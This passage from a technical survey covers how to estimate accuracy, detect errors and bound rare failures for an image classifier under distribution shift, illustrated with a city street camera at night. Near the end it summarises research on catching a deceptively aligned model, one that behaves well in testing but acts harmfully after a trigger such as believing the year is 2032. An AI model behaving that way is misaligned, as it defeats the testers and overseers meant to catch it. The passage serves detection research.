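Marchant and colleagues replace this with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's answer. In the example, p is about 5% and the loss is close to zero. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. It also made the bounds more reliable. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported failure rates at or below δ, but Marchant and colleagues found that with both losses the bounds failed at a rate above δ when δ was small. An engineer therefore shouldn't read δ = 1% as a literal 1% chance that the bound fails.

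Theory has not removed the need for an assumption of this kind. The classical bound, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, takes as a starting point, applies to problems with two classes:

night error ≤ daylight error + discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy is the largest Δ of any rule in a chosen family. The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of daylight and night error that a single rule in the family can achieve. This λ is unrelated to the weight used in correcting estimates. If the best rule is wrong on 3% of daylight crops and 4% of night crops, λ is 7%. Computing λ generally requires night labels.

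Stavropoulos tightens the bound by replacing the daylight error and the discrepancy with one quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error. For each rule f in the family, take the share of night crops on which the classifier disagrees with f, and subtract f's own error rate by day. The shift multiaccuracy error, M, is the largest of these differences, and

night error ≤ M + λ.

To prove the bound, let f be the rule with the lowest joint error. The classifier can be wrong at night only where it disagrees with f or where f is wrong. Its disagreement with f at night is at most M plus f's daylight error, and adding f's night error gives M + λ. If M is 20% and λ is 7%, the night error is at most 27%. M can be computed from labelled daylight crops and unlabelled night crops, but λ still cannot be observed.

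A related line of theory lets the learning algorithm refuse to return a classifier when it cannot certify one. The algorithm must accept if the unlabelled images from deployment have the same distribution as the training images, and whenever it accepts, its error must stay within a stated limit that again includes λ. Existing results mostly concern simple families of rules, such as a single flat boundary between two classes, and assume a known form for the training distribution. The algorithm may also refuse whenever the distributions differ, so it could refuse every night and still meet its guarantee.

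## Deciding whether to trust the model on a single image

An estimate of 73% accuracy at night does not show which answers are wrong. To act on some answers and pass the rest to a person, the city needs a runtime monitor, a component that accepts or rejects each answer during use. Researchers have built some monitors to detect images unlike the training data and others to detect wrong answers.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

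| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image like the training data | A pedestrian at noon, labelled "pedestrian" | A cyclist at noon, half hidden by a van, labelled "vehicle" |
| Image unlike the training data | A cyclist under a street lamp at night, labelled "cyclist" | A parking meter in the dark, labelled "pedestrian" |

A monitor that detects unfamiliar images rejects some that the model would classify correctly and accepts familiar ones that it gets wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers should therefore judge a monitor by the errors it catches. They also point out that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they brightened the photographs in CIFAR-10, one setting reduced a network's accuracy by about 13%, but the network still classified more than 80% of the pictures correctly. Benchmarks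 differ on whether such pictures count as out-of-distribution (OOD). The "full-spectrum" benchmark used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats altered pictures of known classes as in-distribution, while others treat them as OOD.

Guérin and colleagues tested how many of a network's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They paired three standard image sets with nine kinds of unfamiliar images each: three with new classes, three with changes such as blur or extra brightness, and three with deliberate alterations meant to fool the network. They tested two networks on each pairing, for 54 cases in all. They knew where every image came from, so they could simulate the perfect detector. Even with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the cases, because those errors were on familiar images.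 With altered images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

These figures depend on the mix of images. Suppose the street classifier is wrong on 50 of 1,000 daylight crops and 270 of 1,000 night crops. A detector that flags every night crop and no daylight crops catches 270 of the 320 errors, or 84%, but also discards 730 correct answers. With the same daylight crops but only 100 night crops, 27 of them misclassified, it catches 27 of 77 errors, or 35%.

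Novelty still matters when no answer could be right. Guérin and colleagues accept this for new classes, since a classifier of cats and dogs cannot label a frog correctly. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) similarly argues that, even for known classes, some changes to an image leave the task without a sound answer. If a headlamp turns a whole crop white, the street classifier might answer "none of these" and happen to be right. But it would give the same answer if a pedestrian were standing there, so the city should reject the crop whether or not the answer is right.

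A "none of these" class covers new objects only if its training examples resemble them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It recognised bottles and cans as "none of these" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

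### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most monitors compute a score for each image and accept the model's answer if the score is high enough. The simplest score is maximum confidence, the classifier's confidence in its top answer. It usually falls if the network moves towards giving the same answer for all dark crops.

The energy score uses the logits z_1 to z_K directly:

energy score = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

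Logits of 14, 12, 11 and 10 give 83% confidence, and so do logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The energy score is 14.2 in the first case and 4.2 in the second, so it can reveal a drop in all the logits that leaves confidence unchanged.

Other scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score is

s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ,

where e(x) is the feature vector from a late layer, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how features vary together within classes. With a single feature, the distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the nearest class average. If pedestrians average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and no other class is closer, a crop with a feature value of 1 is at distance 4. The nearest-neighbour score avoids class averages and uses the distance to the k-th closest training image.

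Engineers can set the threshold without any night images, for example at the value that accepts 95% of daylight validation crops. This determines the share of daylight crops the monitor rejects, but not the share of unfamiliar images or errors it accepts. When Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models this way, scores based on the logits accepted more than 60% of the out-of-distribution images on average.

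AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random image the monitor should accept scores higher than a random image it should reject. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Before using a published AUROC, the engineers should check whether the images to be rejected were unfamiliar ones or ones the model got wrong.

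### Good novelty detectors can be poor error detectors

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger measured both abilities in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026). They took 56 versions of ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet in different ways and applied 21 existing detectors to each, without training any detector on new classes. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the detectors. The GRAM detector uses statistics of the features at several layers.

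| Detector | Right against wrong answers, known classes | Right answers against new classes | Wrong answers against new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM detected images of new classes well but was no better than chance at detecting misclassified images of known classes. Maximum confidence detected these errors best, but often failed to distinguish them from images of new classes.

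Detection of novel images improved with the classifier's in-distribution accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level it worsened very slightly on average, with a correlation of −0.08, though the decline was pronounced for some detectors and absent for others. Most of the low-accuracy models had been trained to resist deliberate alterations to images, so the initial improvement may partly reflect that training. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that engineers should test a detector with the model they will use. None of their eight OOD test sets contained ImageNet's classes, so the study does not show how well any detector would handle a familiar kind of object in unfamiliar conditions, such as a pedestrian at night.

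*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) provides more direct evidence about errors on shifted images of known classes. It averages the AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong answers over 77 test sets, 75 with digital corruptions and two with unusual photographs or artistic renditions.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
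| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Plain confidence outperformed energy and both distances on all three networks. On ViT-B/16, images the model got wrong even tended to be closer to the training data by Mahalanobis distance than images it got right.

CANARY, the method Shin and Kim propose, adds a distance to confidence. It removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, because confidence already reflects most of what those directions say about the class. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th closest training image of the predicted class. It then converts confidence and distance to percentiles, s_m and s_r, using correctly classified validation images, and combines them:

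S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r

Suppose w is 0.7 and two crops both have s_m = 0.5. A typical-looking "pedestrian" with s_r = 0.5 scores −0.69, while an odd one with s_r = 0.01 scores −1.87, so the monitor rejects the odd one first. CANARY's AUROC matched or exceeded that of confidence in 379 of 385 comparisons, but the average gains in the table are below 0.01. CANARY also misses errors on images that look typical of the wrong class. If a dark parking meter has the features of an ordinary pedestrian, neither confidence nor distance will reveal the mistake.

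Li and colleagues show how such overlaps arise. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.54. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images, improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images of known classes. This makes it a poor choice for a city that wants correct predictions at night.

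### Familiarity and accuracy in radar images

The share of images that are familiar to a model could still be a useful summary, if models with a higher share also classify more of the images correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on radar images. The researchers trained 50 copies of a network on simulated images with heavy added noise. They counted an image as familiar if its nearest-neighbour distance was within the range covering 99% of a noisy reference set.

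Across the 50 copies, the share of familiar images had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only one of four datasets, real radar images taken at angles similar to those in training (r = 0.36). On real images from a higher angle, the correlation was 0.02. For one copy, 92% of the simulated images counted as unfamiliar once the noise was gone, yet it classified 91% of them correctly. Clean images differ from noisy ones but are probably easier to classify.

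The score was more informative about individual images in the dataset where the correlation held. In the four copies that Rainey and colleagues examined closely, accuracy was 10 to 24 percentage points higher on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. But 52% to 78% of the answers on unfamiliar images were still right, so rejecting every answer on an unfamiliar image would discard many correct ones.

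### Choosing how many answers to refuse

In selective prediction, a classifier outputs a prediction only when its score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of images that receive a prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. The invented example below uses 1,000 night crops, with maximum confidence as the score.

| Confidence required | Crops refused | Errors left | Selective risk |
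|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 270 | 27% |
| 60% | 200 | 150 | 19% |
| 80% | 450 | 60 | 11% |
| 95% | 750 | 20 | 8% |

Refusing the first 200 crops removes 120 errors and 80 right answers. Raising the requirement from 80% to 95% removes only 40 more errors, along with another 260 right answers. The model made the last 20 errors with high confidence, and this score can't separate them from the remaining right answers.

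The best threshold depends on what happens to refused crops. If a person checks each one, and an error costs five times as much as a check, the 80% threshold has the lowest total cost of the four, equivalent to 450 + 5 × 60 = 750 checks. If an error costs ten times as much, the 95% threshold is better, with a total of 950 compared with 1,050 for the 80% threshold. The engineers need labelled night crops for this calculation, because the same threshold might give a different error rate by day, such as 1%.

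### Conformal prediction

Instead of refusing, a classifier can return several labels. Conformal prediction chooses this set so that it contains the right label at a stated rate, such as 90%. With 999 labelled daylight crops kept out of training, it works as follows:

1. For each crop, compute 1 minus the probability the classifier gives to the right label.
2. Sort these scores and let q be the 900th smallest.
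3. For a new crop, return every label for which 1 minus the probability is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A crop with 60% for "pedestrian" and 35% for "none of these" gets both labels.

The guarantee requires the new crop and the 999 labelled crops to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If no scores tie, the new crop's score is equally likely to take each of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even for a bad classifier, though its sets will be large. The 90% rate is an average over all crops, so it could be 94% on nine tenths of them and 54% on the rest.

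Night crops are not exchangeable with daylight crops. If the classifier gives the right label a probability below the 30% cutoff on a quarter of night crops, the prediction sets for night crops contain the right label only 75% of the time. A set that misses the right label can still look certain. If the classifier labels a parking meter "pedestrian" with 95% confidence, "pedestrian" is the only label in the set.

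Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore the guarantee by giving each crop the same weight, p_t(x)/p_s(x), that reweighting uses to estimate accuracy. The cut-off q is now the smallest value for which

(weight of daylight crops with scores up to q) / (weight of all daylight crops + weight of the new crop) ≥ 90%.

This method has the same requirements as reweighting, including a daylight counterpart for every kind of night image. Suppose the 999 daylight weights add up to 999 and a new crop has a weight of 200. All the daylight crops together then make up only 999/1,199, or 83%, of the total weight, so no cut-off is high enough and the set must contain all four labels. A dark shape that never occurs by day would have an infinite weight and get the same uninformative set.

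Calibrating on labelled night crops removes the need for the weights. With 99 such crops, q is the 90th smallest score. The rate on later crops from the same source averages 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration samples.

### Alarms over a stream of images

A single odd crop may just be a rare event, but a run of them suggests that conditions have changed. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built an alarm for such changes. They pair each new image with a random old one and have a small network guess which is newer. If nothing has changed, the guess is right half the time, whatever the network has learned. After n guesses, S_n of them right, the alarm's value is

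M_n = exp(S_n) / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ.

Each right guess multiplies M by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. Without a change, these factors average to 1, so M is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present one. The probability that M ever reaches a threshold C is then at most 1/C. Raising C reduces false alarms but delays detection.

| Threshold | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Fewest images before an alarm | Approximate delay if 80% of guesses are right |
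|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 10% | 7 | 13 |
| 100 | At most 1% | 13 | 26 |
| 1,000 | At most 0.1% | 19 | 38 |

If fewer than about 62% of guesses are right, M tends to shrink, so this version can miss a subtle change indefinitely.

Luo and colleagues tested the alarm on simulated camera images from an aircraft taxiing along a runway as day turned to night. With a threshold of 100, it sounded in all 100 trials, after an average of 14.5 evening images. An earlier method, which builds its martingale from conformal prediction, took 161 images on average and missed the change in 34 trials. In 300 trials without a change, the new alarm sounded falsely twice.

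They used only one image from each taxiing sequence, to avoid correlated frames. The city would also have to space out its crops, which would lengthen the delay. It should compare each night with earlier nights, or the alarm will sound every evening. Restarting the alarm nightly with a threshold of 100 would allow up to three or four false alarms a year on average. The alarm detects a change in the images, which may not affect accuracy, so the engineers would still need to label some of the new crops after it sounds.

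## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

The engineers can check an accuracy estimate or tune a monitor with a few hundred labelled crops because the classifier makes plenty of mistakes on them. If it misses a person lying in the road only once in a million crops, a test of that size will almost certainly contain no such mistake. To estimate that rate, they need either a very large test or a method that doesn't rely on failures turning up by chance.

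### What a test without failures shows

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n images without a failure, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

failure rate < 3/n.

Testing 10,000 crops without a failure puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million labelled crops with no failures. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of crops, and the same claim takes about 4.7 million crops.

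A camera that delivers 100,000 crops a night would supply three million in a month, but they would not be independent. The month might include nobody lying in the road, or one person who lies there for ten minutes and could appear in hundreds of crops. Labelling errors also matter more at this scale. If annotators mislabel one crop in a thousand, about 3,000 of the three million labels will be wrong, which could hide real failures or create false ones.

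### A failure rate depends on the source of images

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem in a form that also fits image models. Given an input distribution D, a model M and a rule C that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

The same model can have a different failure rate under a different input distribution D. Suppose one crop in a million shows a person lying in the road and the classifier misses half of these people, so its failure rate is one in two million. If a nightclub opens beside the camera and such scenes become a hundred times as common, the rate rises to one in 20,000. Wu and Hilton cite such shifts as a reason to study tiny probabilities. They also point out that a system may process far more inputs in use than in training.

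Ordinary sampling doesn't require engineers to describe the distribution D, because the camera supplies images from it. The other methods here need a mathematical description of D, a way to generate inputs from it, or at least a sample of the network's activations on it. Nobody can write down the probability of a street photograph, but an engineer can specify random noise added to one photograph, or the probabilities of a simulator's settings for lamps, weather and poses. The result then applies to that noise or that simulator, and may poorly predict how the network behaves on real street photographs.

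### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws images from a second source, q, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the difference:

failure rate under p = average over images from q of [p(x)/q(x)] · 1[failure].

Here p(x) is the probability of image x under the stated distribution, and the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio plays the same role as in reweighting daylight errors, but the engineers choose q themselves, so they can calculate the ratio exactly.

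For example, their simulator might put a person lying in the road in one scene in 10,000. They build a version that does so in half of its scenes and is otherwise the same. Each scene with a person lying in the road has a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000. They generate 2,000 scenes, and the classifier misses 20 of the 1,000 people lying in the road and nobody else. The estimated failure rate is 20 × (1/5,000)/2,000, or two in a million. With 20 failures, the relative error is about 22%. Plain sampling would take about ten million scenes to produce as many failures.

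The estimate can miss any kind of failure that q doesn't make more common. Suppose the classifier also misses every cyclist carrying a ladder, and one scene in 100,000 contains such a cyclist. The true failure rate is then 12 in a million. There is about a 98% chance that none of the 2,000 scenes contains such a cyclist, in which case the estimate stays at two in a million and its calculated error doesn't reflect the missed failures. If one did appear in a scene without a person lying down, that scene would have a weight of about 2, and the estimate would jump to about one in a thousand. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true rate, but nearly all of them are too low.

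Wu and Hilton point out that any search for failures can supply q, as long as the engineers can compute the ratio. Their own methods, for language models, use gradients to find words that raise the score of the rare output. Photographs are harder because they have so many pixels. If p and q treat pixels independently, the ratio is a product over all of them, so a 1% difference in the same direction at each of 10,000 pixels changes it by a factor of about 10⁴³. A few images can then dominate the average.

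### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. For an image classifier, they use a score s(x), the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right class. A score of zero or more counts as a failure, and a score just below zero means that the classifier was nearly wrong. With a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

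P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the level before).

The procedure chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N images from the stated distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level at the score that the top tenth of the images reach, or at zero if that score is above zero.
3. Record the share of images at or above the level, and discard the others.
4. Copy the remaining images at random until there are N again.
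5. Make many small random changes to each copy, undoing any change that takes its score below the level.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

Without step 5, the set would consist of many copies of a few images. A rule called Metropolis–Hastings rejects some of the changes so that the images still follow the stated distribution. If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero.

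In an ideal case, six levels each have a probability of 0.1, and the failure rate is one in a million. With 10,000 independent images at each level, the relative variance of one recorded share is

(1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009.

The relative variances of the six levels add up to 0.0054, and the square root of that gives a relative error of about 7%. Plain sampling with n images has a relative variance of about 1/(n × 10⁻⁶), so it would need about 185 million images to reach the same error.

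This comparison of 60,000 images with 185 million leaves out the network runs in step 5, which the engineers need after every small change. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues made 1,000 changes to each copy. At that rate, five rounds with 10,000 copies take 50 million runs, so splitting reduces the number of runs less than fourfold. The reduction grows quickly for rarer failures. For a failure rate of one in a billion, splitting would take about 80 million runs to reach a relative error of 9%, and plain sampling would take about 123 billion.

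The copies are also not fully independent, so Webb and colleagues had to check the accuracy by experiment. They began with a small network that takes six numbers and predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had proved, for each of 500 properties of this network, whether any input violates it. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that had one and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs found no violations for 8 of the properties with the rarest violations.

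They then tested trained image classifiers. They took a single photograph or handwritten digit, changed every pixel by a random amount up to some limit, and estimated how often this changed the classifier's answer.

| Images | Network | Plain sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, and small photographs in ten classes | Two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 billion samples, about 20 minutes | A few minutes |
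| Small photographs in 100 classes | DenseNet with about 2 million parameters | 5 million samples, about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The two methods agreed closely wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. For smaller noise limits, the splitting estimates fell smoothly to much lower probabilities, but there was no independent measurement to compare them with. The photographs needed more changes per copy than the digits, which have about a quarter as many input values. A street crop could have many more input values than the photographs.

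Another experiment shows how much the failure rate depends on the stated distribution of inputs. Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. During this training, its failure rate fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data.

For the street classifier, the same method could estimate how often sensor noise would change the answer for one dark crop of a cyclist. It couldn't estimate how often the classifier misses people in unusual positions, because pixel noise doesn't change a person's position. To estimate that, the engineers could apply splitting to a simulator, making small changes to settings such as the angle of a body or the position of a lamp instead of to pixels. Webb and colleagues did not test this.

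Splitting can also miss failures when the score doesn't rise gradually as images get closer to them. Suppose a certain sticker on a jacket makes the classifier answer "vehicle", but half the sticker has no effect. The surviving images would move towards whatever gradually lowers the classifier's certainty, such as blur, and might never include the sticker. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be unsuitable when an attacker is looking for failures, because the region containing those failures may have a probability below the chosen minimum, or even zero.

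### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling and splitting both have to produce failing inputs. This can be infeasible even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits that looks random. Nobody has the computing power to find an input with a particular hash, but if we treat the output as random, the probability of that hash is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

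Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation methods can estimate a failure rate without any failing inputs. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations or logits, and estimate the failure rate from the tail. The simplest version treats the margin between the rare output's logit and the highest logit as normally distributed, with a failure occurring when the margin reaches zero. If the margin averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, a failure is five standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. But a small error in the fit can change the estimate greatly. If the standard deviation were 2.2, the probability would be almost ten times as high.

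In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) explains that a normal distribution fitted to the bulk of the logits did not match their tails well. This led to quadratic logit decomposition, which uses the observed values instead of a fitted curve. It splits the activation vector just before the logits into two uncorrelated parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so n inputs give n² artificial activation vectors, and counts how many would produce the rare output.

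Suppose a failure occurs only when both parts have extreme values, and each part is extreme in one street crop in a thousand. If the parts are independent, a failure occurs once in a million crops, so a test of 10,000 crops will probably contain none. But about ten of those crops have an extreme first part, and about ten have an extreme second part. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 are failures. The estimated failure rate is therefore one in a million, which matches the true rate.

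But uncorrelated parts may still be dependent. If darkness tends to make both parts extreme, the second might be extreme in one of every 50 crops where the first is. The true failure rate would then be 20 in a million, which is 20 times the estimate. There would still be about an 80% chance that the 10,000 crops contained no failures, leaving the error undetected.

Wu and Hilton compared the methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were sequences of tokens (words or word fragments) drawn independently from eight distributions, and a "failure" meant that the model's top prediction was a particular token, chosen at random. For every model and distribution, they tested 256 of these tokens, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and gave each method computation equivalent to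 about 65,000 runs of the model.

Both versions of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the normal distribution, which was barely better than always guessing the same constant. The importance sampler that chose each token independently did better on smaller models, and the one that took combinations of tokens into account did better on larger ones. Activation extrapolation can take any kind of input, but these results come from small language models and don't show how well it would work on an image classifier.

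### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

The ranking of these methods depends partly on the error measure. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of one in a billion and an estimate of two in a million have almost the same squared error, although the first is too low by a factor of 1,000. Losses based on ratios avoid this problem, but the usual ones are infinite or undefined when the estimate is zero, which happens whenever importance sampling finds no failures.

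Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody using such a method in practice would have those probabilities. They propose a loss that needs no adjustment of the estimates:

loss = r^(α−2) · ∫ (t − r) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = e.

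Here r is the true rate, e is the estimate, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the loss finite when e is zero. The factor in front makes an error by a given ratio count about equally for common and rare failures. The parameter α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. These are the losses when ε is negligible:

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
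| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |

Parulekar and Liu also built a version of multilevel splitting that works on activations instead of inputs. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations near the model's output, then applies splitting to vectors drawn from that distribution. On Wu and Hilton's test problems, with α = 1.5, this method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better than the new method because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Importance sampling often returned zero for those outputs.

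A city that would rather overestimate the rate of missed pedestrians than underestimate it might choose a different method from a city that mainly wants the closest estimate. But the differences between methods are uncertain for the rarest outputs, because the "true" rates are also estimates. An output with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%. Splitting on activations can also count vectors that no real input would produce. Parulekar and Liu present their results as a diagnostic and warn against treating them as a safety certificate.

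### Calculating the rate without running any inputs

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Center (2026) reported a method that doesn't run any inputs through the network. They studied untrained multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The weights were random, and the inputs followed a normal distribution.

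For example, if a unit's input is normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the unit sets negative values to zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Running 10,000 random inputs through the unit would estimate this average with a standard error of about 0.006. For a whole network, the method calculates the cumulants of the activations at each layer from those at the layer before. The first cumulants are the averages, the next are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. Tracking higher cumulants takes more computation but usually gives a more accurate answer when the layers are wide.

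Wu and colleagues compared this method with plain sampling at the same number of arithmetic operations, in networks with 256 units per layer. The method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, sampling was better than the most detailed version of the method. Counting operations also makes the method look more efficient than it is, because minor steps that add few operations took up most of the running time.

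The rare-event test involved estimating how often a unit's value exceeded a high threshold. Using about as many operations as it takes to draw 5,695 plain samples, the method kept its relative error below 30% for probabilities down to about two in a million. At probabilities that low, plain sampling with the same number of operations would usually return an estimate of zero. The method did better than all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695.

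### The Center's case for such methods

The Alignment Research Center is mainly concerned with AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. The usual safeguard is to search for inputs that lead to such suggestions and train the assistant on them. But there are far too many inputs to search, and users may try some that testers never considered. The Center proposes treating the search as a random process and estimating its chance of success, even if it has not yet succeeded. If a harmful suggestion required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, and each was active on 1% of inputs, the probability would be (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. A sample would almost certainly not contain that event, but someone who had identified the features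 could calculate its probability.

The hardest case is a deceptively aligned system, which has harmful aims but behaves well during testing. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it fake newspapers from 2032, but the model might notice inconsistencies, such as an implausible president. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't get right, so that a tiny share of the newspapers would be convincing, and then estimating the failure rate over all of them. If three neurons each responded to one detail, an estimator could use the network itself to determine that the model fails when all three are active, even if no one had found a newspaper that activates them together. According to the Center, a deceptive system would fail far more often than a harmless one, so a rough estimate could be enough to distinguish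 them.

The researchers also hope to train models to lower the estimated failure rate. Ordinary training can reduce a failure only if it appears among the training examples. An estimate calculated from the weights could show which weight changes would make a failure rarer, even if it had never happened. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this kind of training by fitting a small network to the outputs of a random network with twice as many units per layer. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

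The broader conjecture behind this work is the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 Alignment Research Center post giving one researcher's own view, states it for averages over random networks. For every architecture and degree of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator should do at least as well as sampling. He has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. A model that deliberately behaves well on test inputs would break that assumption.

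### Trained networks and real images

The calculation for random networks relies on their weights having no particular structure, but training gives weights a great deal of structure. The Center's post on tail risk says that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate. It illustrates the problem with a complicated function h that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. One layer outputs both the input x and the value h(x), and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks that the two values match, which they always do. But an estimator that describes one layer at a time, and can't capture how h(x) depends on x, would treat the two values as independent and put the chance of a match at 50%.

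The proposed remedy is to record each new piece of structure as it forms in the network during training, and give that information to the estimator. In the 2026 post, the researchers admit that they don't yet have one non-trivial example that they fully understand, and they call continued failure to find good ones "a huge red flag". No efficient method is likely to give accurate probabilities for every possible network, so the Center hopes to do well enough on networks whose training it can follow.

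A separate difficulty is that real inputs, such as pictures from a street camera, are available only as examples, whereas a normal distribution has a formula. The 2026 post acknowledges that some facts about the world have to come from observation. For example, studying a chatbot's weights would not reveal how often people ask it for help with homework. The post proposes using examples to fit a description of the inputs, then calculating the model's behaviour on that description. In the simplest case, the inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown average. Estimating the average from the examples and then calculating the model's mean output gives a smaller error than running the examples through the model. Photographs are far more complicated than single numbers, however, and the Center has spent very little time on this problem, according to the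 post.

None of this work estimates a rare failure rate for a trained image model on natural photographs. Only Webb and colleagues tested trained image classifiers, and they did so by adding artificial noise to one picture at a time. The city's realistic options at present are therefore plain sampling and a simulator, and the simulator's results depend on what its designers put into it. If the simulated streets had no parking meters, even a perfect estimator would put the chance of mistaking one for a pedestrian at zero.

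## Using the estimates in a safety evaluation

The city can run the classifier in some conditions, switch it off in others, or refuse to act on some of its answers. To choose, it needs to know how often the classifier is wrong, how often each condition occurs, and how serious an error would be in that condition.

### Weighting each condition

If w_c is condition c's share of the crops met in use (its exposure) and e_c is the error rate in that condition, then

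overall error rate = Σ_c w_c · e_c.

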